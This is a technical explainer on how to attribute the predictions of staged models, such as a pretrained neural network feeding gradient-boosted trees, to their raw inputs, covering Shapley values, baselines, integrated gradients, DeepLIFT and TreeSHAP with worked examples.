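# Explaining models built in stages: attributing a prediction to raw inputs when a neural network feeds a tree-based classifier

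## Composed models and what it means to attribute a prediction

A composed model is a predictive model that consists of two or more learned models in a row, where the output of one is the input of the next. With two stages it has the form

$$f(x) = g(h(x)).$$

Here $x$ is the raw input, for instance the pixels of an image, the words of a text or the fields of a record; $h$ is the first model and $g$ the second. In a common arrangement, $h$ is a neural network that turns the raw input into a list of numbers, and $g$ is a collection of decision trees that turns the list into a prediction. A doctor who gets a diagnosis from such a model, or an applicant who gets a refusal, may want to know which pixels or fields the prediction depends on. There are fast methods for finding this out for neural networks, and others for trees, but a composed model is neither purely a network nor purely trees. *Explaining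 a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2022) treats the general case, a chain of any number of models.

### The two stages

*Multilingual Voicemail and Answering Machine Detection via Pretrained Audio Embeddings* (Altwlkany and Paric, 2026), for example, describes a two-stage model for telling from the first few seconds of an answered call whether a person or a machine picked up. The first stage is CNN6, a neural network with 4.8 million parameters that other researchers had already trained to label many kinds of sounds. It takes a spectrogram, which records how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time, and returns 512 numbers. The second stage uses LightGBM, a program that builds decision trees, to classify those numbers as "human" or "machine". Altwlkany and Paric trained only the second stage and kept the network "frozen", meaning they did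 not change its parameters.

A neural network trained for one task can supply useful numbers for another. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and puts them through a simple nonlinear function. The last layer turns its input into scores for the categories of the original task. Those categories are usually no help with a new task, but the last layer's input often is, so one removes that layer and keeps its input. Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) did this early on in *DeCAF*, with a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 kinds of object. They froze its weights, read off the values in its late hidden layers, and trained simple classifiers on those values for other tasks. The best layer to use has to be found by trial. On one standard set of object photographs, the layer just before the final one gave accuracy about 1 to 2% lower than the layer before that. Replacing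 the final layer with one that returns its input unchanged has the same effect as removing it, and in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) this step exposes 2,048 numbers per image. A network used this way is called a feature extractor, and each number in its output is called a learned feature.

The second stage is a tree ensemble, a sum of many decision trees. Each branching point of a tree holds a threshold question about one learned feature, such as "is feature 17 greater than 0.3?". The answers lead a case down to a leaf, and every leaf has a fixed value. If $z = h(x)$ is the vector of learned features, the output of $K$ trees, in the form that Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, give it, is

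$$g(z) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(z),$$

where $f_k(z)$ is the value of the leaf that $z$ reaches in tree $k$. Suppose there are only two trees, and a recording reaches a leaf worth 1.2 in the first and a leaf worth −0.4 in the second. The total is 0.8. For a yes-or-no task, the logistic function then converts this score into a probability, here about 0.69.

In gradient-boosted trees, the main case, the training program adds trees one at a time. It keeps the earlier trees fixed and looks for the new tree that most reduces the error of the sum, with a penalty for large trees and large leaf values. The "gradient" here is the derivative of the training error with respect to the current prediction. Many explanation methods need a different gradient, the derivative of the finished model's output with respect to its inputs. Random forests, another kind of tree ensemble, are trained differently, but as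 XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* points out, the finished model has the same form.

### Why people build models in stages

Building a model in stages is appealing largely because it can reuse a network that someone else has paid to train. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduces a large general-purpose image network, reports strong results on a range of vision tasks using only the output of the frozen network. Labelled examples are also often scarce. Altwlkany and Paric had about 3,500 labelled recordings, of which only 800 were of humans. They chose boosted trees partly because trees of limited depth are less prone to overfit a small dataset, and partly because boosted trees run fast on an ordinary processor. Keeping the stages separate also let them replace the classifier without changing the network.

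In medicine, labels are few, and they are expensive because someone qualified has to read each recording. Taleshinosrati, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared nine pretrained networks for electrocardiograms, the electrical traces of the heartbeat, in *FOUND-AF*. They tested how well each network's features worked for detecting atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder. They froze all nine networks and put the same kind of XGBoost classifier behind each, so that differences in results would reflect the learned features and not the classifier.

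Other pipelines arise because the data are mixed. A patient's record may hold an X-ray alongside columns for age and smoking status, and a tree ensemble can use the X-ray only after it has been converted into columns. *MulTaBench* (2026), a benchmark of 40 datasets that combine tables with images or text, encodes the images and text with pretrained networks, compresses the result to 30 numbers, and adds these to the ordinary columns. The trees in such a model receive age directly, while the pixels pass through the network first. *STRABLE* (2026) compared 445 pipelines on 108 real tables with text entries. Pipelines that first encoded the text and then passed the resulting numbers to a separate learner beat models that processed text and numbers jointly.

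*MulTaBench* reports that pretrained networks for tabular data are now more accurate than boosted trees, so trees are no longer the strongest second stage for every purpose. It also reports that extractors tuned to the task do better than frozen ones. The boundary between the stages remains, because even a tuned extractor passes a vector of learned features to a separate model.

Sometimes the first stage belongs to another company. A credit score is itself the output of a predictive model, and VantageScore's *Credit score models today* states that some lenders feed third-party models into their own custom models along with many other variables. In the United States, the lender pays the credit bureau an additional fee for the score when it obtains the credit report, according to *Fair Lending Implications* from the FDIC, a federal bank regulator. Credit scores are a type of consumer score,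 which the World Privacy Forum's *The Scoring of America* defines as a number that describes or predicts people's characteristics, habits or predilections. A bank that puts a purchased score into its own model has built a composed model, even though it may never learn how the first stage works.

### Attribution, baseline and efficiency

An attribution is a number that measures an input's share in one prediction. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) describes the task as distributing a model's score for a specific case over the features of that case. We call that case the explained input. For a loan model, the attributions show an applicant how much each field mattered to the decision. An attribution is negative when the input pushed the output down. Attributions describe the model, not the world. If a mortality model gives blood pressure a large attribution,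 lowering the patient's blood pressure would not necessarily lower the risk.

A share has to be a share of something, and the output alone does not settle what. Consider a model that gives a patient a 30% risk of death. Whether that figure calls for explanation as high or as low depends on whom one has in mind for comparison. The case that supplies the comparison is the baseline, written $x'$, and the quantity to divide up is the difference $f(x) - f(x')$. An attribution method has the property called efficiency if the attributions $\phi_i$ of the $d$ inputs add up to exactly this difference:

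$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual baselines: all zeros, the average case, a case drawn from the training data, or something suited to the type of data, such as a blurred copy of the image. The choice greatly affects the explanation. Chen and colleagues explained a model's prediction of 15-year mortality for a 74-year-old man. When they used baselines from the whole population, age and gender contributed most. When they used other older men, gender no longer contributed, age counted for less and physical activity counted for much more. Both explanations are correct, but the second comes closer to answering the question an epidemiologist would ask.

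A carelessly chosen baseline can also hide the contribution of some inputs. An input whose actual value equals its baseline value gets no credit, because switching from one to the other changes nothing. Chen and colleagues found that when the baseline was an all-black image, dark pixels in photographs received little attribution even where they were clearly part of the object. When they used 1,000 random training images as baselines instead, the dark pixels received a substantial share.

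### The Shapley value

Efficiency fixes the total of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. The most widely used rule for dividing it comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing a joint payoff among players. All inputs start at their baseline values and are switched to their actual values one at a time, in some order. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that input is switched, taken over all possible orders.

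To write this as a formula, let $N$ be the set of all $d$ inputs and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when the inputs in the set $S$ have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in output that input $i$ causes when exactly the members of $S$ have gone before it. The fraction in front is the proportion of orders in which that happens, since there are $|S|!$ ways to order the members of $S$ and $(d-|S|-1)!$ ways to order the inputs after $i$, out of $d!$ orders in total. Efficiency holds because the changes in any single order add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, and so do their averages over all orders.

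With two inputs there are two orders, and both fractions equal ½. Sarpong and Commey use the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, with the explained input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0):

| Order of switching | Movement at $x_1$ | Movement at $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, then $x_2$ | $f(1,0) - f(0,0) = 0$ | $f(1,1) - f(1,0) = 1$ |
| $x_2$, then $x_1$ | $f(1,1) - f(0,1) = 1$ | $f(0,1) - f(0,0) = 0$ |
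| Average | ½ | ½ |

In each order, the input that changes second gets all the credit, so averaging over the two orders gives each input half. If the baseline is (1, 0) instead, $x_1$ already has its actual value and only $x_2$ changes. The attributions become 0 and 1, even though the function and prediction are the same.

The main argument for the Shapley value is a uniqueness theorem. No other rule satisfies efficiency, treats interchangeable inputs alike, gives nothing to an input that never changes $v$, and respects sums (the attributions for a sum of two functions are the sums of the attributions for each). But the theorem takes $v$ as given. Sundararajan and Najmi stress that an input's absence can be defined in several ways, each of which leads to a different "unique" answer.

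### From one baseline to many

When the comparison is with a group $D$ of cases, such as a sample of the training data, the natural definition of $v(S)$ is an average. One keeps the inputs in $S$ at their actual values, fills in the others from each baseline in turn, and averages the outputs. The Shapley formula only subtracts values of $v$, multiplies the differences by fixed weights and adds them up, so it makes no difference whether one averages before or after applying it. Therefore

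$$\phi_i(f, x, D) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x' \in D} \phi_i(f, x, x').$$

The attribution against a set of baselines is the average of the attributions against each baseline. The total to divide up is now $f(x)$ minus the average output over the set. A method can therefore work with one baseline at a time and average the results at the end.

Averaging the baselines first and computing a single attribution takes less work, but it generally gives a different answer from averaging the attributions for each baseline. For the product function again, suppose the explained input is (1, 1) and the two baselines are (0, 0) and (1, 1). The first baseline gives attributions of ½ and ½, and the second gives 0 and 0 because it is identical to the explained input, so the average is ¼ for each input. The averaged baseline is (½, ½), which may not resemble anything in the data, and it gives attributions of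 ⅜ each. The totals also differ, ½ against ¾, because the output at the averaged baseline is not the average of the outputs at the two baselines. The shortcut is safe for linear models, where the two are equal.

Filling in absent inputs from a baseline can create combinations that never occur. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data, the calculation above still evaluates the function at (1, 0). An alternative definition of $v(S)$ avoids this by averaging only over cases that match the explained input on everything in $S$, but it can give credit to an input the function ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi show this with $f(x, y) = y^2$, which ignores $x$. Nearly all the data are (1, 1) and (1, 2) in equal numbers, and the explained input is a very rare case, (5, 5). Its output of 25 exceeds the average by about 22.5. Because only this case has $x = 5$, fixing $x$ raises the average to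 25 just as fixing $y$ does, so each input receives half of the 22.5. Under the baseline definition, $x$ receives nothing. Chen and colleagues prefer baselines for this reason, since someone debugging a model needs to know which inputs it uses. They add that the alternative is much harder to estimate.

### A running example

A composed model with three inputs is small enough to work out by hand. The baseline is (0, 0, 0) and the explained input is (1, 1, 1). The extractor produces two learned features:

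$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad h_2 = x_3.$$

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. The first learned feature combines two raw inputs, as a network might combine two pixels. The second passes $x_3$ on unchanged, like an age column alongside an image. One small tree, standing in for the ensemble, outputs 1 if $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both greater than 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

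| | $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0, 0, 0 | ReLU(−1) = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Explained input | 1, 1, 1 | ReLU(1) = 1 | 1 | 1 |

The output rises from 0 to 1, so attributions with the efficiency property must add up to 1. The extractor combines $x_1$ and $x_2$, while $x_3$ interacts with them only in the tree. How much of the increase is due to each input?

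## Why methods made for one type of model stop at the boundary between stages

With three inputs, running the model on all eight combinations of baseline and actual values answers that question. Each additional input doubles the number of combinations, so a 100-by-100-pixel image has $2^{10{,}000}$. Model-specific methods avoid this work by using the internal structure of one type of model. One family traces derivatives, or ratios that play the same role, back through a neural network. The standard method for trees, TreeSHAP, computes exact Shapley values by traversing each tree. Neither approach works unchanged when a neural network feeds a tree-based model.

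### Tracing derivatives through a network

The derivative of the output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes as that input changes. In a network, these derivatives take little computation, because a single backward pass uses the chain rule to get them all by multiplying the derivatives of successive layers. On their own, though, they make poor attributions. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, a baseline of 0 and an explained input of 2. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. The derivative at $x = 2$ is therefore 0, even though $x$ is responsible for the whole rise.

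Their method, integrated gradients, uses the derivatives all along the straight line from the baseline to the explained input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The integral is the average slope along the line, and the factor in front is the distance that input $i$ travels. In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is ½. The distance is 2, which gives the correct attribution of 1. A program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient computations.

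Efficiency follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up the slopes along a line gives the total change in the function's output. According to a footnote in the paper, the function must be continuous everywhere for this to hold. Networks made of ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling operations meet this condition. The attributions are generally not Shapley values. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline (0, 0) and explained input (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, whereas the Shapley value gives each input half.

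DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, replaces derivatives with ratios of finite differences. One runs the network on the baseline and on the explained input and records how far the value of each unit moves. Every operation then gets a multiplier, which states how much of the movement in its output each unit of movement in its input accounts for. For a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight. For a nonlinear function $y$ of a single number $u$, the rescale rule sets it to

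$$m = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta u} = \frac{y(u) - y(u')}{u - u'},$$

where $u'$ is the value of $u$ at the baseline. Multipliers combine as derivatives do: one multiplies them along each route from an input to the output and adds up the routes. The attribution is the combined multiplier times the input's own movement. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that this amounts to ordinary backpropagation with the derivative of each nonlinear function replaced by the ratio. In the example above, $u = 1 - x$ falls from 1 to −1 while $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ falls from 1 to 0. The ratio is ½ where the derivative is 0, and $x$ again receives ½ × 2 = 1. The rescale rule applies only to nonlinear functions that take a single input.

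### How TreeSHAP works

TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for a tree ensemble. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) sets out the algorithm, and *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) proves that the version that uses baselines is correct. The proof depends on each split testing one input.

Consider one leaf and the tests on the path to it. An input that is switched on has its actual value, and one that is switched off has its baseline value. Each test on the path then falls under one of four headings:

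- Both values pass, so the switch makes no difference here.
- Neither value passes, so no combination of switches reaches this leaf.
- Only the actual value passes, so the input has to be on.
- Only the baseline value passes, so the input has to be off.

A case therefore reaches the leaf exactly when some set $A$ of inputs is on and another set $B$ is off. (If the same input would have to be both, nothing reaches the leaf.) With so simple a condition, the sum over all subsets in the Shapley formula shrinks to one term. If the leaf has value $c$ and the sets have $a$ and $b$ members, then

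$$\phi_i = \frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}\,c \ \text{ for } i \in A, \qquad \phi_i = -\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}\,c \ \text{ for } i \in B.$$

Suppose a leaf adds 6 to the output, and a case reaches it when inputs 1 and 2 are on and input 3 is off. If the inputs are switched on one at a time, inputs 1 and 2 both come before input 3 in only two of the six possible orders. In both of these, the second switch raises the output by 6 and input 3 then lowers it by 6. Averaged over all six orders, the changes are 1 for input 1, 1 for input 2 and −2 for input 3, which matches the formula.

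The program traverses the tree once, updates $A$ and $B$ at each split, and adds up the contributions of the leaves. Shapley values are additive, so the attributions for an ensemble are the sums of those for its trees. For $K$ trees with at most $L$ leaves each, the running time grows as $KL$ for each baseline. Another version uses no explicit baselines. At a split on an input that is off, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. Its running time grows as $KLq^2$, where $q$ is the depth of the trees. Applying the Shapley formula directly to $M$ inputs would take on the order of $KLM2^M$ steps.

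With 1,000 trees of depth 6 and 64 leaves each, $KLq^2$ is about 2.3 million. With 512 inputs, as in the voicemail detector, the factor $2^M$ alone has 155 digits. Sampling is the usual way to avoid computing such a sum in full, but it is also slow. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that low-variance sampling for their kidney disease data, with 333 inputs, would have taken almost two days of processor time.

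*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) has since made TreeSHAP's running time almost independent of tree depth. On twelve XGBoost models, it ran between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on a CPU, and it has replaced the older code in XGBoost. It still works on trees in which each split tests one input.

### Why the gradient is zero

For a composed model, the chain rule gives

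$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial g}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

The second factor in each term, the network's derivative, is easy to compute. The first factor is the derivative of $g$, which is 0 except at the trees' thresholds, because a small change to a learned feature almost always leaves the case in the same leaf of every tree and the output unchanged. At the thresholds, the output jumps and the derivative does not exist. Away from them, every term is zero, and so is the sum, regardless of the network's derivatives.

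In the running example, the straight line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) consists of the points $(\alpha, \alpha, \alpha)$, where $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2\alpha - 1)$ and $h_2 = \alpha$.

| $\alpha$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output | $\partial h_1/\partial x_1$ | $\partial f/\partial x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
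| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output's entire rise happens at $\alpha = 0.75$, where $h_1$ passes 0.5. Everywhere else, its derivative with respect to each input is 0. Integrated gradients therefore gives all three inputs an attribution of 0, although the attributions should add up to 1. Using more points on the line does not help, because the function violates the method's continuity condition. *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) rules out the original method for boosted trees for this reason and extends it to functions with jumps.

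DeepLIFT can handle a single threshold because it compares values on either side of the jump. When $h_1$ moves from 0 to 1, so does the result of the test "$h_1 > 0.5$", and the ratio of the two changes is 1. But the tree then combines the results of two tests, and the rescale rule does not cover a nonlinear function of two inputs. One could rewrite the combination as a small network, but there are several ways to do it. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the test results, each 0 or 1. A unit that outputs 1 when $s_1 + s_2 > 1.5$ gives each test half the credit. The expression $s_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(s_1 - s_2)$ matches that unit's output for all four combinations of $s_1$ and $s_2$, yet it gives all the credit to $s_1$ under the usual convention that ReLU has slope 0 at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues object to DeepLIFT because two networks that compute the same function can receive different attributions.

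*TreeGrad-Ranker* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) computes gradients for decision trees in time proportional to the number of leaves. It gives each input of the trees a probability of being on. The expected output changes smoothly with these probabilities, so the method can take its gradient with respect to them. But backpropagation through the extractor requires the derivative of the trees' output with respect to the value of a learned feature, which is still zero.

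### Why no single raw input decides a branch

TreeSHAP runs perfectly well on the second stage alone, where it treats the learned features as the inputs. The trouble starts when the attributions are supposed to go to pixels or words. At the split "$h_1 > 0.5$" in the running example, the branch depends on $x_1$ and $x_2$ together:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ | Is $h_1 > 0.5$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | no |
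| on | off | 0 | no |
| off | on | 0 | no |
| on | on | 1 | yes |

None of TreeSHAP's four headings describes $x_1$ at this split. Switching it on leads to the "yes" branch if $x_2$ is already on and makes no difference otherwise. This case is mild because two consecutive splits, "is $x_1$ on?" and "is $x_2$ on?", could replace the original. If the extractor computed $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ instead, either input alone would be enough to reach the "yes" branch, and the tree would need two copies of everything below it. A learned feature that depends on thousands of pixels can require exponentially many branches.

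In real extractors, a learned feature can take values other than its actual and baseline values when some pixels are on and others off, so those two values no longer determine which branch a case takes at a split. One pixel also usually affects many learned features, so switching it on can change the outcome of several splits at once, but TreeSHAP relies on being able to set the inputs tested at different splits independently.

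### What "impossible" can mean

Chen and colleagues write that model-specific methods "generally cannot be used to explain a series of models". A stronger claim, that model-specific attribution is impossible for a network followed by trees, would need all of these premises:

1. Gradient methods need a continuous function, and DeepLIFT needs a rule for every operation.
2. A tree ensemble's output is constant apart from jumps, and its tests combine in ways the rescale rule does not cover.
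3. TreeSHAP needs each split to depend on only one of the inputs that are to receive attributions.
4. A split on a learned feature depends on many raw inputs.
5. No other method can make use of the structure of both stages.

The first four claims are true of the usual network followed by trees, so the standard methods fail when applied unchanged. The fifth does not follow from them and is false, because Merrill and colleagues' extension uses the structure of both stages, as does Chen and colleagues' procedure for chaining DeepLIFT and TreeSHAP.

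Shapley values are defined for a composed model, so attributing its predictions to raw inputs is not impossible in that sense. Once the baseline is fixed, the formula needs only the model's outputs at combinations of actual and baseline input values, and a composed model has an output for each combination. Integrated gradients come closer to being undefined, because the theorem behind them does not cover functions with jumps.

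It might also mean that the attribution is defined but takes too long to compute, as exact Shapley values usually do. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) observes that exact computation is generally feasible only when a model has structure that an algorithm can exploit. There is evidence against a general solution for composed models. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) uses weighted majority games, in which each player has a number of votes and a group wins if its votes reach a quota. Deciding whether a particular player ever makes a difference is co-NP-complete, which means that every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

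A very simple composed model can reproduce such a game. The extractor computes one weighted sum, and a single split compares it with a threshold. If the baseline is all zeros and the explained input is all ones, the weights are the votes, and an input has a Shapley value of zero exactly when it never changes the outcome. A fast exact method for all composed models would therefore also solve the voting problem. This result applies to exact values in the worst case. If the weights are small whole numbers, one can count the winning groups quickly by keeping running totals, and sampling can always give estimates.

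Often the obstacle is that people have no tool that computes the attribution. XGBoost's built-in function returns one number for each column given to the trees, so for an image model it returns attributions for learned features but not for pixels. Sometimes the obstacle is access. Chen and colleagues point out that when a bank feeds a purchased credit score into its own model, the bank and the score's owner each have a proprietary model they cannot share. The bank cannot rerun the whole pipeline with altered raw inputs, so it cannot even estimate the attributions by sampling.

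### Hard cases

The boundary between stages does not affect TreeSHAP's attributions when the first stage only transforms each input separately. Suppose it converts a person's weight from pounds to kilograms. A split at 80 kilograms is the same as a split at about 176 pounds, and the same single input decides it. Every combination of actual and baseline values reaches the same leaves as before, so the attributions do not change. The same is true if the first stage takes the logarithm of a column.

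One-hot encoding, which turns a category into several yes-or-no columns, needs more care. Suppose a loan model has one column for "rents" and another for "owns", and outputs 1 when "rents" is 0, "owns" is 1 and income is high. The baseline is a renter with a low income, and the input to explain is an owner with a high income. All three columns have to change, so TreeSHAP gives each a third of the credit, and housing receives ⅔ in total. To compute these shares, it evaluates applicants who both rent and own, and others who do neither. If the two housing columns are treated as one input and always change together, housing and income receive half each.

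The difficulty is easy to remove here because each column depends on only one raw input, so that input's switch still determines every split on that column. Laberge and Pequignot extended their proof and program to this case. The SHAP library, the most popular software for these methods, did not support it in 2022. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) instead wraps the encoder and the model in one pipeline and applies a model-agnostic method, which needs only the pipeline's outputs.

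Principal component analysis is much simpler than a neural network, but it still complicates attribution because it replaces the original columns with weighted sums of them. A split on a component is therefore a slanted boundary in the original data, and the weights alone don't determine how to share the credit. Suppose a component has weights 3, 2 and 2, and its inputs all go from 0 to 1. If the split is at 3.5, any two inputs are enough to pass it, and each receives ⅓. If the split is at 4.5, the first input must be one of the two, and the attributions become ⅔, ⅙ and ⅙. This is the same voting problem as before, and a tree with many such splits contains many linked versions of it.

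If the trees come first and the network second, each split again uses one raw input. TreeSHAP still fails, because it requires the final output to be a sum over trees. Suppose one tree adds 2 when $x_1$ is on, another adds 1 when $x_2$ is on, and the next stage computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(s - 2)$ from their sum $s$. TreeSHAP correctly attributes 2 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$ for the sum. But the final output is 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise, so each input should get ½. Lundberg and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no simple way" to adjust Shapley values exactly for a nonlinear transformation of the output.

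In principle, one could merge the whole model into a single tree by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, and so on. Each final leaf would hold the network's output for that combination of leaves, and TreeSHAP would work on the result. But 100 trees with 64 leaves each would produce up to $64^{100}$ leaves, a number with 181 digits.

Much simpler second stages cause the same problem. Merrill and colleagues describe lenders who convert an applicant's score from boosted trees into a rank so they can approve a fixed share of applications. TreeSHAP explains the score exactly but not the rank. Marzouk and colleagues show that baseline Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time for a tree ensemble's numerical output, but that computing them is NP-hard when the output is a class chosen by vote. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) finds a similar difference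 in models without trees. Computing SHAP explanations is tractable for linear regression but #P-hard (at least as hard as a large class of counting problems) for logistic regression, which only adds a logistic function at the end.

When the second stage is linear, the boundary makes no difference to gradient methods, because the composed model is a network with one more layer, $f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j h_j(x)$. Integrated gradients is linear, so a raw input's attribution is the weighted sum of its attributions for the learned features. DeepLIFT treats the $w_j$ like any other weights. Adding a logistic function keeps the model continuous, and DeepLIFT's rescale rule covers it because it has a single input. Someone who wants to use these methods unchanged can therefore replace the boosted trees with logistic regression, if the loss of accuracy is acceptable.

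## Explaining the classifier by its learned features

The most common workaround is to stop at the boundary. One runs TreeSHAP on the trees alone and reports which learned features mattered.

In the running example, the learned features change from (0, 0) at the baseline to (1, 1) at the explained input. An input reaches the leaf with value 1 only when both features equal 1, so TreeSHAP gives $h_1$ and $h_2$ an attribution of ½ each. The attributions add up to 1, the total increase in the composed model's output.

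The result shows that, for this case and this baseline, the tree depends equally on the two learned features. It does not determine how to divide the credit for $h_1$ between $x_1$ and $x_2$, or even the share of $x_3$, which the extractor passes on unchanged. The ½ comes from dividing the credit between two learned features, and dividing it among three raw inputs may give a different number.

The attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$ only if the trees' baseline is $h(x')$, the learned features of an actual baseline case. Using the average of each learned feature instead causes the same problem as averaging raw baselines. Even with a proper baseline, TreeSHAP can evaluate the trees at combinations of learned features that no raw input can produce. Suppose two learned features are $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-u)$, so at most one can be positive. When $u$ goes from −1 to 1, the features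 go from (0, 1) to (1, 0), but TreeSHAP also evaluates the trees at (1, 1).

### What readers learn from these explanations

The usefulness of such an explanation depends mostly on what the features are. In *AI for Regulatory Affairs*, Han, Ceross and Bergmann (2025) used 42,000 Chinese product descriptions to build models that sort medical devices into the three risk classes of China's regulator. BERT, a language model, turned each description into an embedding of 768 numbers, and XGBoost classified these embeddings with 86% accuracy. TreeSHAP gave highly stable explanations, but they acknowledge that it attributes predictions to dimensions of the embedding rather than to words.

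A regulator therefore learns that dimension 212, say, pushed a device towards the highest risk class. This falls short of the paper's own standard, which is that an explanation should let a regulatory scientist see whether the reason was invasive use, critical function or some other recognisable factor. The paper's word-level explanation of a different classifier, a support vector machine, comes closer to meeting that standard. For a resorbable screw that fixes fractures, it showed that "screw" pushed the prediction towards the highest class and "fixing" pushed it towards the middle one.

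A dimension number also has meaning only within the network that produced it. The paper names a Chinese version of BERT in some places and an English one in another, and dimension 212 of one has no particular relation to dimension 212 of the other.

The features are easier to understand in *NOTAI.AI* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), which presents an XGBoost detector of AI-generated text. Of its 22 features, 15 describe style and readability, such as average word length. Six measure how predictable the sentences are to a language model, and the last is the score of a neural detector that another team had trained. The system reached an F1 score of 0.97 on part of RAID, a benchmark of human and AI-generated texts, compared with 0.91 for XGBoost with the neural score alone. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

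On average, the neural score had the second-largest TreeSHAP attributions of the 22 features. Someone whose essay the system flags can check a claim about word length against the essay, but they can learn only that another detector rated the text as suspicious from an attribution to the neural score, not which passages raised that score. This information matters because the neural detector gave 27.6% of the human-written texts a score of at least 0.5. A lending model that uses bought scores can have the same problem, because the inputs to those scores may be hidden.

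The system's website also lets users subtract chosen attributions from the output. The authors warn that the result is not what the model would predict without those features. In the running example, subtracting the ½ for $h_1$ from the output of 1 leaves ½, but the tree outputs 0 if $h_1$ returns to its baseline value.

*Explainable Multimodal Deep Learning Integrating Imaging and Clinical Data* (You, Wang et al., 2026) also explains predictions partly by learned features, although its second stage is a neural network and not a tree ensemble. The model screens for mouth lesions that may become cancerous, using a white-light photograph, a fluorescence photograph and 23 yes-or-no questions about the patient. SHAP traces its predictions back to individual questions in the questionnaire, but only as far as learned features for the photographs.

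The attributions show that current tobacco use was the most influential questionnaire answer overall. In one case, the white-light image counted against a lesion, the fluorescence image counted for one, and the questionnaire decided the prediction. The attributions do not show which part of either image mattered, so a clinician cannot tell whether the model responded to the lesion or to a reflection on a tooth.

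### Mixing the features and undoing the mix

There is a deeper problem than unreadable features, because the same composed model can have different learned features. Suppose an engineer adds a step at the end of the extractor that replaces $h_1$ and $h_2$ with

$$u_1 = h_1 + h_2, \qquad u_2 = h_1 - h_2.$$

The engineer also adds a step at the start of the classifier that recovers the originals, $h_1 = (u_1 + u_2)/2$ and $h_2 = (u_1 - u_2)/2$. The two steps cancel out, so every raw input gets exactly the same prediction as before. The attributions at the boundary do change:

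| Features at the boundary | Baseline | Explained input | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1, h_2$ | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ |
| $u_1, u_2$ | 0, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 |

The second mixed feature has the same value in both cases, so it receives no attribution. Switching $u_1$ alone from 0 to 2 changes both $h_1$ and $h_2$ from 0 to 1, so $u_1$ receives all the attribution.

The same construction works with any number of features. Let $M$ be an invertible matrix, and replace the extractor's output $h(x)$ with $Mh(x)$ and the classifier $g(z)$ with $g(M^{-1}u)$. If $h(x)$ and $h(x')$ differ, we can choose $M$ so that their difference becomes a vector with a single nonzero entry, and that one mixed feature then receives all the attribution. Attributions to the raw inputs, computed on the composed model $f$, stay the same because $f$ is still the same function.

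The mix has this effect only if it combines features. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) proves that transforming each feature separately, such as converting pounds to kilograms, leaves Shapley values unchanged. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) proves the same for Shapley values that divide up the variance of a model's output.

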